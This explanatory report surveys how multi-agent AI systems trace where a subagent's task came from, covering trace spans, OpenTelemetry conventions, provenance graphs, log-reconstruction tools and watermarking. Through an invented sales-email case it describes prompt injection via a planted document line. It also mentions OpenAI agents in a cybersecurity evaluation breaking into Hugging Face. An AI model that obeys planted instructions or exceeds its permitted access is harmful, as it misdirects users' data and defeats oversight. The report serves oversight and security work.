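# Tracing where a subagent's goal came from in multi-agent AI systems

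## Agents, subagents and the question of who set a task

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It searches files, runs code or sends a message, reads the result, and chooses its next step. Many AI systems now consist of several agents. One splits a job into parts and hands them to others, which may split them again. An agent's task may come from the user, the company that set up the product, another agent, a document that an agent happened to read, or the model itself. *Goal provenance* is the record, or the reconstruction, of which of these sources gave rise to an agent's task, and how.

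Engineers who run large computer systems have long logged which program called which, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, published a vocabulary for describing how one piece of data came from another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on both traditions in a survey of 71 works on tracing language-model agents, 24 of them from 2026 and 17 of them preprints without peer review. Tracing an agent's task differs from this earlier work because a language model reads the sources and writes the task in its own words.

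### What an agent reads

The word "agent" can refer to a model or to a running copy of it. An *agent instance* is one running copy with its own *context*, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. Many instances can share the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and still work on different things because their contexts differ. So the question of who set a task has to be about a particular instance.

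A model's context combines text from several sources into one long stretch. The *operator*, the company or developer who builds a product on the model, writes a system prompt with standing instructions. The user makes a request. Tools return results, such as a web page, a file or a database row, and other agents send messages.

Model makers do not want their models to treat all of this text alike. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-level one when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, uses the word *principals* for the parties whose instructions count, namely Anthropic, operators and users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude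 should treat any instructions inside them only as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. These rules set out how a model ought to behave. Finding out whether a particular instance followed them in a particular run requires examining that run.

### Orchestrators, subagents and briefs

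An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a job and hands parts of it to other agents. A *subagent* is an agent instance that another agent starts to do one of those parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which a lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches in its own context and reports back, and the lead agent then decides whether to start more research or finish. This arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary chats.

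The separate contexts that make subagents useful also hide where a task came from. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance that returns only its result, so the orchestrator does not see how the subagent reached it. In Anthropic's software kit for agent developers, a new subagent does not receive its parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. The parent passes it only a single string of text, the *task brief*, which an orchestrator writes to tell a subagent what to do.

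Anthropic's engineers say that a good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In their early system, some briefs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given such briefs, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The brief didn't specify a year, so the first subagent chose part of its goal itself. Any list of possible sources for a subagent's goal therefore has to include the model.

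Products differ and change quickly. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for subagents in its programming tool Claude Code, gives a longer list of what a subagent started with in July 2026: its own system prompt, usually the project's standing instruction files, and sometimes a list of other agents it can message. A variant called a fork inherits its parent's whole conversation. Subagents can start their own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. The agent that launched a subagent can send it corrections while it works, so the task may differ from the original brief. A user can type a subagent's name after an @ sign to make sure that subagent runs, but Claude still writes the brief.

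A request can also gain authority as it passes through such a system. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic treats an orchestrator as an operator or user for its subagents, and treats what they send back as conversational input. Suppose an orchestrator reads a request in a web page and copies it into a subagent's brief. The orchestrator received the request as information it was free to ignore, but the subagent receives it as an instruction from a principal.

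### The execution graph

The *execution graph* of one run of such a system is the network of model calls, tool calls and agent starts, with links recording which led to which. In an ordinary business workflow, an engineer draws this graph in advance, and anyone can consult it to see why a step happened, but agents have no such drawing. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) stresses that the model produces the graph as it runs, choosing tools, parameters and subtasks based on what it has seen so far, and that the same request can lead to a different graph on the next run.

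Wang and colleagues sort the contents of the graph into artefacts and occurrences, a distinction that is useful for briefs and subagents. An artefact, such as a document, a tool's output or a message, has content that one can compare with other content. An occurrence, such as a search, a tool call or an act of delegation, has an actor and a time interval, and is identified by the fact that it happened. A flat log often combines the two in one record. The start of a subagent is an occurrence and its brief is an artefact, so the question "where did this come from?" has a different kind of answer for each.

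### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise fourth-quarter sales and send the summary to Alice. The operator's system prompt contains a standing instruction to copy the compliance department. The orchestrator retrieves a document containing the sales figures and a line stating that Bob needs the summary too. It starts one subagent, which drafts the summary and returns it. The orchestrator then finds Alice's address with a directory tool and starts a second subagent with the brief "send the summary to Alice, compliance and Bob".

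The second subagent now has three names of equal standing and no explanation of why each was included. This leaves open the question of who set each part of its task.

The simplest answer is that Alice came from the user, compliance from the operator and Bob from the document, but each part is open to question. The user supplied Alice's name and the directory supplied her address, and the message needs both. A model trained on office correspondence might have copied in compliance without being told to. Whoever wrote the line about Bob may have meant it for human colleagues, and may have had no authority to direct this assistant. In one sense, the orchestrator also set the entire task, since it wrote the brief and started the subagent. "Who set it?" is therefore four questions, each about a different relation.

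*Call ancestry* links an operation to the operation that started it, so here it identifies who started the second subagent. That answer is the same for all three recipients because a single act started the subagent for all of them. Call ancestry therefore cannot distinguish Alice from Bob.

*Derivation* links a text to the earlier texts it was made from. Wang and colleagues count copying, extraction, summary, translation and aggregation as derivation, but not merely appearing in the same context or having a similar topic. The question here is which words in the orchestrator's context were used to produce "Alice", "compliance" and "Bob".

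Mishra and Sharad use *delegation* to mean a grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. The grant outlives any single run, and the agent may pass part of it on. *Authority lineage* is the chain of delegations that leads from a subagent's permission back to the person or service that first granted it. In the example, tracing this chain could show that nobody had granted permission to send sales figures to Bob.

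An input has *causal influence* on a task if the task would have been different had the input been absent or different. This is a claim about a run that did not take place, which suggests that nobody can establish it just by reading a log of the actual run. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what made a step happen and what shaped how it happened. For example, one input might cause a second subagent to be created, while another causes its brief to include three names instead of two.

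Researchers have explicitly warned against using any one of these relations as a stand-in for the others. Mishra and Sharad point out that steps sharing a grant of authority need not be causally related, since one grant can cover parallel searches that have no effect on each other. The steps of one causal chain can also run under different grants. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what a step reads from what influences it, since a step may read ten artefacts and depend on only one.

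### Why anyone wants the answer

Engineers want to trace where a subagent's goal came from for debugging. Users of Anthropic's research system complained that its agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing to the live system. In the sales example, the bug might be that compliance never got its copy. Someone would then have to find out whether the orchestrator left compliance out of the brief or the subagent failed to send the message, and the finished summary would look the same either way.

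When an agent causes harm, people want to know who is responsible. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The audit log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that the system chose the add-on during the run. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain. It also distinguishes who had permission to act, which recent work addresses, from who caused an outcome across a chain of agents, which it regards as a largely open question. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, ranks attribution as the most consequential governance question in multi-agent systems, because an agent acting for a user is not the user and the record has to keep them apart. That ranking is a judgement,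 not a finding, but it is easy to see why it would appeal to anyone who has to explain to a regulator how a person obtained sensitive data.

Security staff want to detect hijacked agents. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in a page or file so that an agent reading it will follow the attacker's instructions. The line about Bob could be a colleague's helpful note or an injection, and the brief would read the same either way. Permission records do not help much because, as Mishra and Sharad point out, an injected action still runs under the delegation the user issued, so it looks authorised. Subagents may read material that no person has reviewed, so Anthropic has Claude Code scan each subagent's final report for text that imitates the tool's own system messages. The scan flags or defuses the imitation but does not judge whether the content is malicious.

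The most ambitious use of tracing is to judge whether a system as a whole pursues its user's goal or some other one. This worry became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mishra and Sharad state explicitly that their own records cannot establish intent. A single summary sent to an unexpected address would prove little. If many summaries went to the same address and no user had ever asked for it, an investigator would need to know whether the address came from a planted document, the operator's system prompt or a tendency in the weights that all the instances share, because deleting a document would not remove a tendency in the weights.

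## What execution traces record about who started a subagent

Of the four relations, call ancestry is the easiest to record, because existing logging tools capture it. A web shop may pass one order through dozens of separate programs. With *distributed tracing*, each program logs its work so that an engineer can join the logs afterwards. Developers now use the same technique for agents.

### How a trace joins separate programs

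A *span* is the log entry for one timed operation. It has a name, a start time, an end time and any details a developer adds as *attributes*, such as a model's name. A *trace* is the collection of spans from one run. Each span has its own ID, the ID of its trace and a parent pointer, which is the ID of the span above it.

*Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for these logs, gives an example with three spans. The span "hello" has an empty parent pointer, which makes it the root. The parent pointers of "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations" both contain the identifier of "hello", so they are its children. A reader can reconstruct the tree from these three entries alone.

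Inside one program, the tracing software keeps the current span's identifiers in memory and copies them into each new span. When one program calls another, the caller has to send the identifiers with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard format for this, a line of text named `traceparent` that the caller adds to a web request. It contains a version number, the trace identifier (32 characters), the identifier of the caller's span (16 characters) and two characters of settings.

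When an orchestrator calls a subagent on another machine, the orchestrator's program opens a span for the call and writes that span's identifier into the line it sends with the call. The subagent's program reads the line and opens its own span, with the same trace identifier and the orchestrator's span as parent. If the subagent calls a third program, it sends the same trace identifier but puts its own span's identifier in the parent position. The spans from all three programs then form one tree, even if the programs send their logs at different times.

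According to Google Cloud's documentation, a child span gets its trace identifier and parent pointer from the parent. The subagent's program has no independent record of what started it. The line that carries these identifiers has no field for a signature, so a caller that sends a wrong identifier produces a wrong tree. That is tolerable when one company runs all the programs and wants to find a slow database, but less so when an investigator suspects one of the callers.

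### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

Traces had standard names for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent, as Greptime (2026), a database company, points out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies them. Version 1.41, from spring 2026, is the latest numbered version. It has standard names for a handful of operations, and three of them matter most here:

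- `create_agent` sets up an agent, usually on a remote service such as OpenAI's Assistants API.
- `invoke_agent` runs an agent.
- `execute_tool` runs a tool that a model has asked for.

Starting a subagent corresponds to `invoke_agent`. Creating an agent on a remote service only defines it, and any number of later runs can use that definition.

Version 1.41 has separate spans for remote and local runs. A remote run has a "client" span, because the program writing the span is a client of somebody else's service. A local run, in which a framework such as LangChain or CrewAI runs the agent inside the same program, has an "internal" span. Both spans have the same attributes, except that the remote one can also hold the server's address and port.

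Only the operation's name and the model provider's name are required on every such span. The logging software infers the provider's name, which may be wrong because one company's service may pass requests to another company's model. When available, the span should also include the agent's name, identifier, version and description, the conversation's identifier, and the identifier of any data source the agent used. The recommended attributes are mostly technical, such as token counts and the reason the model stopped writing.

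The system prompt, the model's input and output messages, and its tool definitions are all "opt-in", so a trace includes them only if a developer has turned on recording. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers single model calls, has the same rule. Both documents warn that messages are likely to contain personal data, and both let developers filter or shorten them. These rules are sensible for privacy, but they mean that a trace can follow the conventions fully without containing any task brief.

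None of the attributes on these lists records the agent's goal, the user who made the request or the source of an instruction, though a few come close. The agent's description is general, such as "Helps with math problems", and does not change with the task. The data source identifier could show that the orchestrator used a certain document store, but not that a document in it contained an instruction. A recorded message's role, such as "user" or "tool", does not reliably identify its source. If a framework passes an orchestrator's brief to a subagent in the user role, the log will label the brief "user".

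Developers can add their own attributes. For example, OpenTelemetry's guide to traces suggests recording a customer's ID when the customer adds an item to a shopping cart. A careful team could likewise record the ID of the user behind an agent's task. But an investigator with logs from several teams would have to find out what each team named the field and whether they all filled it in the same way.

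The conventions are also unfinished, and their official status is "Development". The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that this repository had no official release by 21 August.

In April 2026, a contributor with the username Krishnachaitanyakc complained that all `invoke_agent` spans look the same whoever triggered them. The contributor's proposal, *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, would add an attribute with the value "agent" if another agent delegated the work and "direct" otherwise. An engineer can often work this out by following the parent pointers, but the proposal gives a good reason not to rely on them. If agent B's span sits under agent A's, then B ran while A was running. A may have delegated to B, or some other code may have started B for an unrelated reason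 while A's span was open.

Version 1.41 does not include the new attribute. Even if it did, an investigator could learn little from it about whether a person started an agent, because the value "direct" covers user requests, scheduled jobs and ordinary program logic. The contributor chose "direct" over "user" to avoid implying that a human had started the agent, and dropped a third value, "orchestrator", because software cannot reliably distinguish an orchestrator from any other agent.

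### The span tree of the sales summary

A simplified trace of the sales-summary run, without the spans for individual model calls, could look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent` orchestrator | The orchestrator worked on the user's request |
| 2 | 1 | `retrieval` | A search returned the document with the sales figures and the line about Bob |
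| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent` drafter | The first subagent wrote the summary |
| 4 | 1 | `execute_tool` directory | The directory returned Alice's address |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent` sender | The second subagent worked on its brief |
| 6 | 5 | `execute_tool` send_email | The message went to Alice, compliance and Bob |

An investigator can find out which agent started the sender by looking up the parent of span 5, which is span 1, the orchestrator. This lookup requires no interpretation. If the developers set up tracing properly, the answer is about as reliable as anything one can learn about a system of agents.

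The tree does not distinguish between the recipients, however, because the path from the email runs from span 6 to span 5 to span 1 for Alice, compliance and Bob. Sending separate emails would not help, because the trace would then have three `send_email` spans, all with span 5 as their parent, and all three paths would still lead to the orchestrator. The operator's standing instruction about compliance does not appear in the tree, because it was part of the orchestrator's system prompt and no operation fetched it.

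The document appears in span 2, but only as a sibling of the sender. The timestamps would show that the search finished before the sender started, but so did the drafter and the directory lookup, and neither of those put Bob in the brief. Connecting the line in the document to the name in the brief requires links between texts, which provenance graphs add. The tree also doesn't show whether the sender had permission to write to Bob; researchers have proved that a trace does not determine permission.

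A trace without message content and tool arguments would lack most of the last column. An investigator would see that an orchestrator started a "sender" and that the sender used an email tool, but might not learn that Bob was involved.

Span 1, the root of the trace, has no parent. In this example a user typed a request, but the root would look the same if a timer had started the orchestrator, or if another agent had started it and the identifiers had been lost in transit.

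### Where ancestry breaks

Identifiers often get lost when work waits in a queue. An orchestrator may queue ten briefs and finish its own work before subagents pick them up. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, lists background jobs and queues among the places where identifiers fail to be passed on. OpenTelemetry addresses this with the *span link*, an extra pointer that connects a span to one or more others, including spans in a different trace. New Relic, another monitoring company, recommends links for traces that a message queue has split. Links are optional, though, and without one the subagent looks like the start of a new run.

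Links can also record connections that the parent pointer leaves out, since the pointer can hold only one identifier. If a subagent starts only after two others have delivered their results, the tree will show one parent and omit any other agent it waited for.

Retries cause a different problem because they add spans to the tree. When a program repeats an operation, each attempt gets its own span, according to Google Cloud's documentation. If the first attempt to start the sender timed out and the orchestrator tried again, the trace would contain two senders under span 1. None of the attributes OpenTelemetry lists for agent spans marks a retry. An investigator would have to compare the briefs to tell one task attempted twice from two separate tasks, but the orchestrator is a language model and may have worded the second brief differently.

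If another company hosts the subagent, the orchestrator's log will still contain a span for the call. The subagent's own spans join the tree only if the orchestrator's program sends the identifiers, the other company's software accepts them, and that company shares its logs. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* cautions that internal identifiers might reveal sensitive information about a company's systems, and suggests that developers may want to withhold them from outside services. W3C's standard has programs start a new trace when they cannot read the version number of the incoming line. Everything the hosted subagent starts will then trace back only as far as that company's first span.

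Some spans are missing because recording every request in a busy system becomes prohibitively expensive, so companies keep only a sample. W3C gives the example of randomly keeping one trace in a hundred, which would leave 99 incidents in a hundred with no trace. A single random draw for the whole trace keeps or drops a run in one piece, but W3C warns that every trace ends up in fragments if each component decides for itself. A setting in the `traceparent` line indicates to the next program that the caller may have recorded its part, but the next program can ignore it, partly because a caller could abuse it.

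A broken chain can leave different evidence depending on whether the subagent received the orchestrator's identifiers. If it did but the orchestrator's span is missing, the subagent's parent pointer refers to a span that nobody can find, so the investigator knows that something is missing and can ask for it. If the identifiers never arrived, the pointer is empty and nothing in the subagent's span suggests that it had a parent. The second case is worse, because an investigator could easily mistake a delegated task for one that a user requested directly.

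A shared conversation identifier can help find such strays. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, tells developers in its guide *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* to put one on every span that exists because an agent did something, including database queries and background jobs. This groups the pieces of a broken run but does not show which piece started which. Developers have to supply the identifier themselves because the logging software cannot infer where a conversation begins and ends.

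Even when no spans are missing, frameworks record the caller in different ways. The web publishing system Drupal put this information in free-form tags, according to its 2026 proposal *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*. One tag prefix stood for the agent's current run, another for the run of the agent that called it, and two more for conversations, so anyone who wanted to see which agent had called which had to decode the tags. The parent pointers did not yet reflect the calling agent. An investigator who relied on them as the standard intends would have drawn the wrong tree, even though the log contained the correct caller. The proposal found no standard attribute for the caller's run and suggested an improvised one. In the code editor Zed, Brandt and Fenner's *agent* added the caller under a different name, `parent_session_id`.

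The same standard attribute can also hold different things in different systems. In OpenTelemetry's example, the agent identifier belongs to an assistant stored on OpenAI's service, so two simultaneous runs of that assistant would share it. The Drupal proposal would use the same attribute to identify a single run. Agent names can be missing. Claude Code does not set them, according to Honeycomb's documentation, and Honeycomb labels spans without a name "Unknown".

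OpenTelemetry's conventions and Honeycomb's guide differ on which agent the name attribute should identify when one agent delegates to another. OpenTelemetry names an `invoke_agent` span with the operation followed by the agent's name, which implies that the name attribute holds the agent being run. In Honeycomb's guide, an orchestrator calls a billing agent, and the example code names the span after the billing agent but puts "orchestrator" in the name attribute. A search for `invoke_agent` spans with the billing agent in that attribute would therefore return the billing agent's own runs in a system that follows OpenTelemetry's rule, but the runs it started in a system that follows Honeycomb's example.

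## Linking a subagent's task to the text it was made from

An investigator needs a *provenance graph* to connect the line about Bob in the retrieved document to Bob's name in the sender's brief. This kind of graph links texts as well as operations. Researchers built provenance graphs for scientific data long before language-model agents existed, and the tools for tracing agents take their vocabulary from that earlier work.

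### The W3C PROV model

Much of that vocabulary comes from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 standard. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, describe PROV's three core classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. In the sales example, the document, brief and email are entities. The search and each model call are activities, and the user and orchestrator are agents.

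PROV connects these with a small set of relations, of which six matter here:

- `used`: an activity took in an entity. The model call that wrote the brief used the document.
- `wasGeneratedBy`: an activity produced an entity. That model call produced the brief.
- `wasDerivedFrom`: one entity came out of another. The summary came out of the sales figures.
- `wasInformedBy`: one activity passed information to another. The directory lookup informed the model call that followed it.
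- `wasAssociatedWith`: an agent had responsibility for an activity. The orchestrator had responsibility for the search.
- `wasAttributedTo`: an agent had responsibility for an entity. The orchestrator had responsibility for the brief.

Each link runs from a result back towards its source, so an investigator can start at the email and follow the links to everything that went into it. PROV can record that a model call used a document, but it cannot compare the document's text with the model's output.

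### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

Souza and colleagues extended PROV to create PROV-AGENT because the standard has no classes for prompts or model calls. In PROV-AGENT, AI agents are a kind of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls are kinds of activity, and prompts and responses are kinds of entity. When a tool relies on a model's judgement, a `wasInformedBy` link connects the tool's run to the model call. Other links connect the model call to its prompt, its response, and a record of the model's name and settings. A `wasAttributedTo` link connects the response to the agent.

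Flowcept, an open-source system, spares developers from writing these links by hand. They put a one-line marker above a tool's code and wrap the program's connection to the model, and Flowcept captures the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses while the program runs.

PROV-AGENT's `Task` class represents an ordinary computing step, such as a simulation. The paper describes no class for a goal or a task brief, so a brief would appear in the graph twice, as part of one agent's response and as part of another agent's prompt.

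The paper gives five example queries. With them, an engineer can look up:

- the full history of a decision, back to the first input data
- the options the agent had, and its stated reasoning
- the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision
- the later steps that a decision influenced
- where faulty data came from, and how far it spread

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge that builds a part layer by layer. Sensors send data on each layer to a physics model, which predicts how different settings would affect later layers, and another program scores the options. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses one. Each choice is an input to the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones. If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can trace the decision to the tool run that produced it, then to the model call,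 and read the prompt and response.

This demonstration was preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They did not report how often a query found the true source of an error. The printer agent's decisions are also easier to trace than an orchestrator's, because every input has its own name and the agent picks from a scored list. An orchestrator writes its briefs in free text, from a long context in which everything is mixed together.

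### Nine relations in an agent's run

The survey by Wang and colleagues goes further than PROV-AGENT because some of its links depend on the content of the texts. It defines nine relations precisely enough that two people reading the same log should draw the same graph.

| Relation | When it holds | In the sales run |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an artefact to a step | The orchestrator's model call received the document |
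| Generate | A step produced an artefact | That call produced the brief |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The drafter saved a corrected summary over the first |
| Derive | One artefact's content is a transformation of another's | "Bob" in the brief came from the line in the document |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The finished summary led the orchestrator to start the sender |
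| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without the line about Bob, the brief would have had two names |
| Support | One content gives good grounds for a claim or a step | The sales table backs up the summary's revenue figure |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | Two files give different revenue for the same quarter |
| Invalidate | A later item, at least as authoritative, makes an earlier one unusable | The finance team withdraws the figures |

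Use, Generate and Derive keep their PROV meanings, and four others are stronger versions of PROV relations. Support and Contradict are new, and they are useful because a text can derive from a source that doesn't support it. For example, if the drafter misreads the table and reports a rise in sales as a fall, the summary derives from the table, but the table doesn't support it.

Order in time is deliberately not one of the nine relations, because timestamps already record it.

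### Whether any relation means "serves a goal"

None of the nine relations means that a task serves a goal. Support comes closest, because it can apply to a step as well as a claim. A step has no content of its own, so the person drawing the graph has to write down its *precondition*, the statement that must be true for the step to be justified. If the step is starting the sender, the precondition might be "the user wants someone to receive the summary", which the user's request supports.

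Under the survey's rules, though, a Support link can end only at a claim, a final answer or a step, not at a message between agents such as a brief. An investigator could therefore record that the request justified the step of starting the sender, but could not attach a justification to the brief or to Bob's name in it.

Whether a passage supports a claim also does not depend on what any agent read or did during the run. For example, the user's request would support sending the summary even if the orchestrator had ignored the request and acted on a planted instruction.

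Derive and Trigger concern what happened, but not its purpose. Suppose the orchestrator follows a planted instruction to forward whatever the user has asked for to an outside address. The resulting brief would derive partly from the user's words without serving the user. Conversely, the orchestrator might start a subagent to check whether the company has restated its figures. This check helps produce an accurate summary, even though the user never mentioned restatements and the brief might not contain a word of the request.

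The nearest approximation is a pair of links, one showing that the user's request triggered a step and the other that the request supports it. These links are too coarse to show which part of the request the step was for. The user asked for a summary and for its delivery to Alice. The directory lookup serves only the delivery, but both links connect it to the whole request.

Wang and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. They would add a tenth relation if it had its own test and answered a question that no combination of the nine can answer. They excluded six candidates but regard two as still open: a link from an action to the policy that authorised it, and a link for responsibility between agents. The six did not include a link from a task to the goal it serves.

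### Recorded and inferred links

The nine relations also differ in how they are identified, and Wang and colleagues label each link with its origin. The software running the agent records an *instrumented* link during the run. A person or a model adds an *inferred* link afterwards. A *declared* link is the agent's own report, such as a citation in its answer, and is the weakest kind.

Use and Generate are always instrumented. Depend-on is always inferred, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Trigger can be either. Software with a fixed rule to retry after an error can log the error as the trigger, but when a model chooses to start a subagent, as in the sales run, someone has to infer what prompted it. Derive is never instrumented, so no runtime log contains the link that matters most for Bob's name.

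An agent's written reasoning does not solve this problem. If the orchestrator had written "the document says Bob needs this too", an investigator would have a declared link between the document and the task. But a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on something it never mentions. The PROV-AGENT query that retrieves the reasoning behind a printing decision has the same limitation, because it returns the model's response.

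Software can reliably record the reason for a decision when a fixed rule made it. In *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, Aryan and Ekaputra built a coding agent that logs its actions as a PROV graph. When a policy check blocks an action, it writes the reason into the graph, for example "policy: no network commands", and a "why not" query retrieves it. The "why" query returns only the agent's actions in order, each linked to the one before, so a developer asking why the agent edited a file would learn what it did before the edit, but not what the edit was for. Aryan and Ekaputra measured the speed of these queries (about 13 milliseconds for "why") and left their accuracy for later work.

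More detailed logging does not turn an inferred link into a recorded one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers on a budget to log each step rather than each token. They advise spending the rest on the ability to replay steps, which allows tests of what depended on what, and on a fixed procedure for people to judge whether one text supports another.

### Every item in the context becomes an ancestor

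Suppose the company had run PROV-AGENT on the sales example and kept every prompt and response. When the orchestrator wrote the sender's brief, its prompt contained five items: the operator's system prompt, the user's request, the document, the finished summary and the directory's answer. The model call used that prompt and generated the response containing the brief, so an investigator who followed the links back from the brief would reach all five items.

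The graph has no separate node for "Alice", "compliance" or "Bob", so the investigator reaches the same five items from any of these names. Three names and five items make fifteen possible links, but on the simplest account of the run, only three are real, one for each name. The investigator cannot identify those three from a graph that connects a whole prompt to a whole response.

Ancestry becomes less useful for identifying suspicious briefs as a run gets longer. Once an orchestrator has read a web page, the page stays in its context and becomes an ancestor of every brief it writes afterward. A security team that flagged every brief with an untrusted ancestor would soon flag nearly all of them.

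The graph can also miss a source, because it contains only what the software supplied to the model. If the orchestrator copied in the compliance team because it learned to in training, the source is in the model's weights and has no node. The system prompt would still appear as an ancestor, and an investigator could easily mistake it for the source. In the survey's terms, the model call used the system prompt, but the brief did not derive from it.

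A program could easily split the texts into smaller pieces, giving every sentence in the prompt and every name in the brief its own node. Deciding which of the fifteen pairs to link is harder. A search for matching words would find "Bob" in the document, but it would also find "Alice" in both the request and the directory's answer. It would find nothing if the orchestrator had written "the regional manager" instead of Bob's name.

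### Rebuilding finer links from logs

*AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, uses a language model to link a subagent's task to its source text. The system numbers the lines of a log, removes noise with simple rules and cuts long logs into overlapping windows. The model reads each window and fills in a fixed template with agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people, and the relations between them. The system then merges the results and removes duplicates.

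Two of AgentGraph's relations are directly relevant to who set a task. The `assigned to` relation links a task to the agent that received it, and `subtask of` links a task to a larger one. `subtask of` is the closest relation in these graphs to "serves a goal". In the sales run, the model might extract "send the summary" as a task, link it to the sender with `assigned to`, and link it to "summarise and send the fourth-quarter sales" with `subtask of`.

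The system checks this output in two ways. A validator rejects links between the wrong types, such as a `uses` link that does not run from an agent to a tool. Every node and link also points to the log lines that justify it, which a user can click through to read. These checks catch malformed links and make invented ones easier to spot, but a well-formed link can still be false. For example, the model could place "send the summary to Bob" under the user's request and point to real lines of the brief, and the validator would accept it. The paper does not report how often the extracted graph is right.

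AGENTTRAILS, a prototype from New York University, relies much less on a language model. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), who developed it, argue that asking a model to infer links from full logs does not scale. The system starts with exact matches. It collects identifying strings from each tool's response, such as file names, web addresses and storage IDs, and treats them as the keys of that output. It links an earlier output to a later call when the references in the call's arguments include at least one of the output's keys.

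Weaker evidence, such as a shared search term or column name, yields only a *candidate* link. A language model then receives the draft graph and proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and keeps to the permitted types. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits stay distinguishable in the finished graph, so an investigator can decide how much to trust each.

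The method suits work in which tools pass identifiable results to each other. In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log was a sequence of calls, but the rebuilt graph showed that several physical constants were used to compute one intermediate result, which was then used in two separate energy calculations.

In the sales run, AGENTTRAILS could firmly link Alice's address in the email to the directory's answer, because the address is a distinctive string. "Bob" is a common word, so it would probably yield only a candidate link. The exact rule takes its keys from tool responses, so it would not cover the user's request or the operator's instruction about compliance.

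To begin measuring accuracy, Wu and colleagues labelled 234 correct links by hand in ten logs. They call their preliminary results promising but give no score. Independent tests are also lacking, since no benchmark in Wang and colleagues' catalogue covers the whole chain from source to action.

### When only the text survives

All these methods need a log, but an investigator often has only a report that somebody pasted into an email, with no record of the agents that wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing for this situation. Each agent leaves a faint statistical signal, or *watermark*, in its choice of words.

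A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Each agent has a secret key that produces a fixed pattern of numbers as long as the vocabulary. The program shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's identity and the text just before the next token, adds a small multiple of the pattern to the scores, and undoes the shuffle. This makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and the two groups change as the text goes on.

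An auditor who holds all the keys can repeat the shuffle for every token in the finished text. For the token at position *j* and a possible author *a*, the auditor looks up the number that *a*'s pattern assigns to that token, written x_j(a). The score for a stretch of *w* tokens starting at position *t* is the average:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

The average is positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the other agents, because their numbers roughly cancel out. The auditor slides a 64-token window along the text and divides it where the leading agent's advantage shifts.

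Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations among four, five or six agents, all using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to divide up the text without a key, got less than a third right. Two older watermarking schemes adapted to the same job came much closer, at 74% to 84%. Adding the signal did not significantly change the model's scores on two sets of 100 mathematics problems.

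To measure the effect of editing, the researchers altered four-agent texts and told the detector where each agent's passage began and ended, which made its job easier. The share of correctly assigned tokens fell by the following amounts, relative to unedited text:

| Edit | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cutting off the last quarter | 0.6% |
| Translating into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
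| Replacing 10% of passages with unmarked text | 5.6% |

Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders also made little difference in most settings, but heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal. The paper does not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. The method works only if every agent's operator agreed to add the signal before the text existed.

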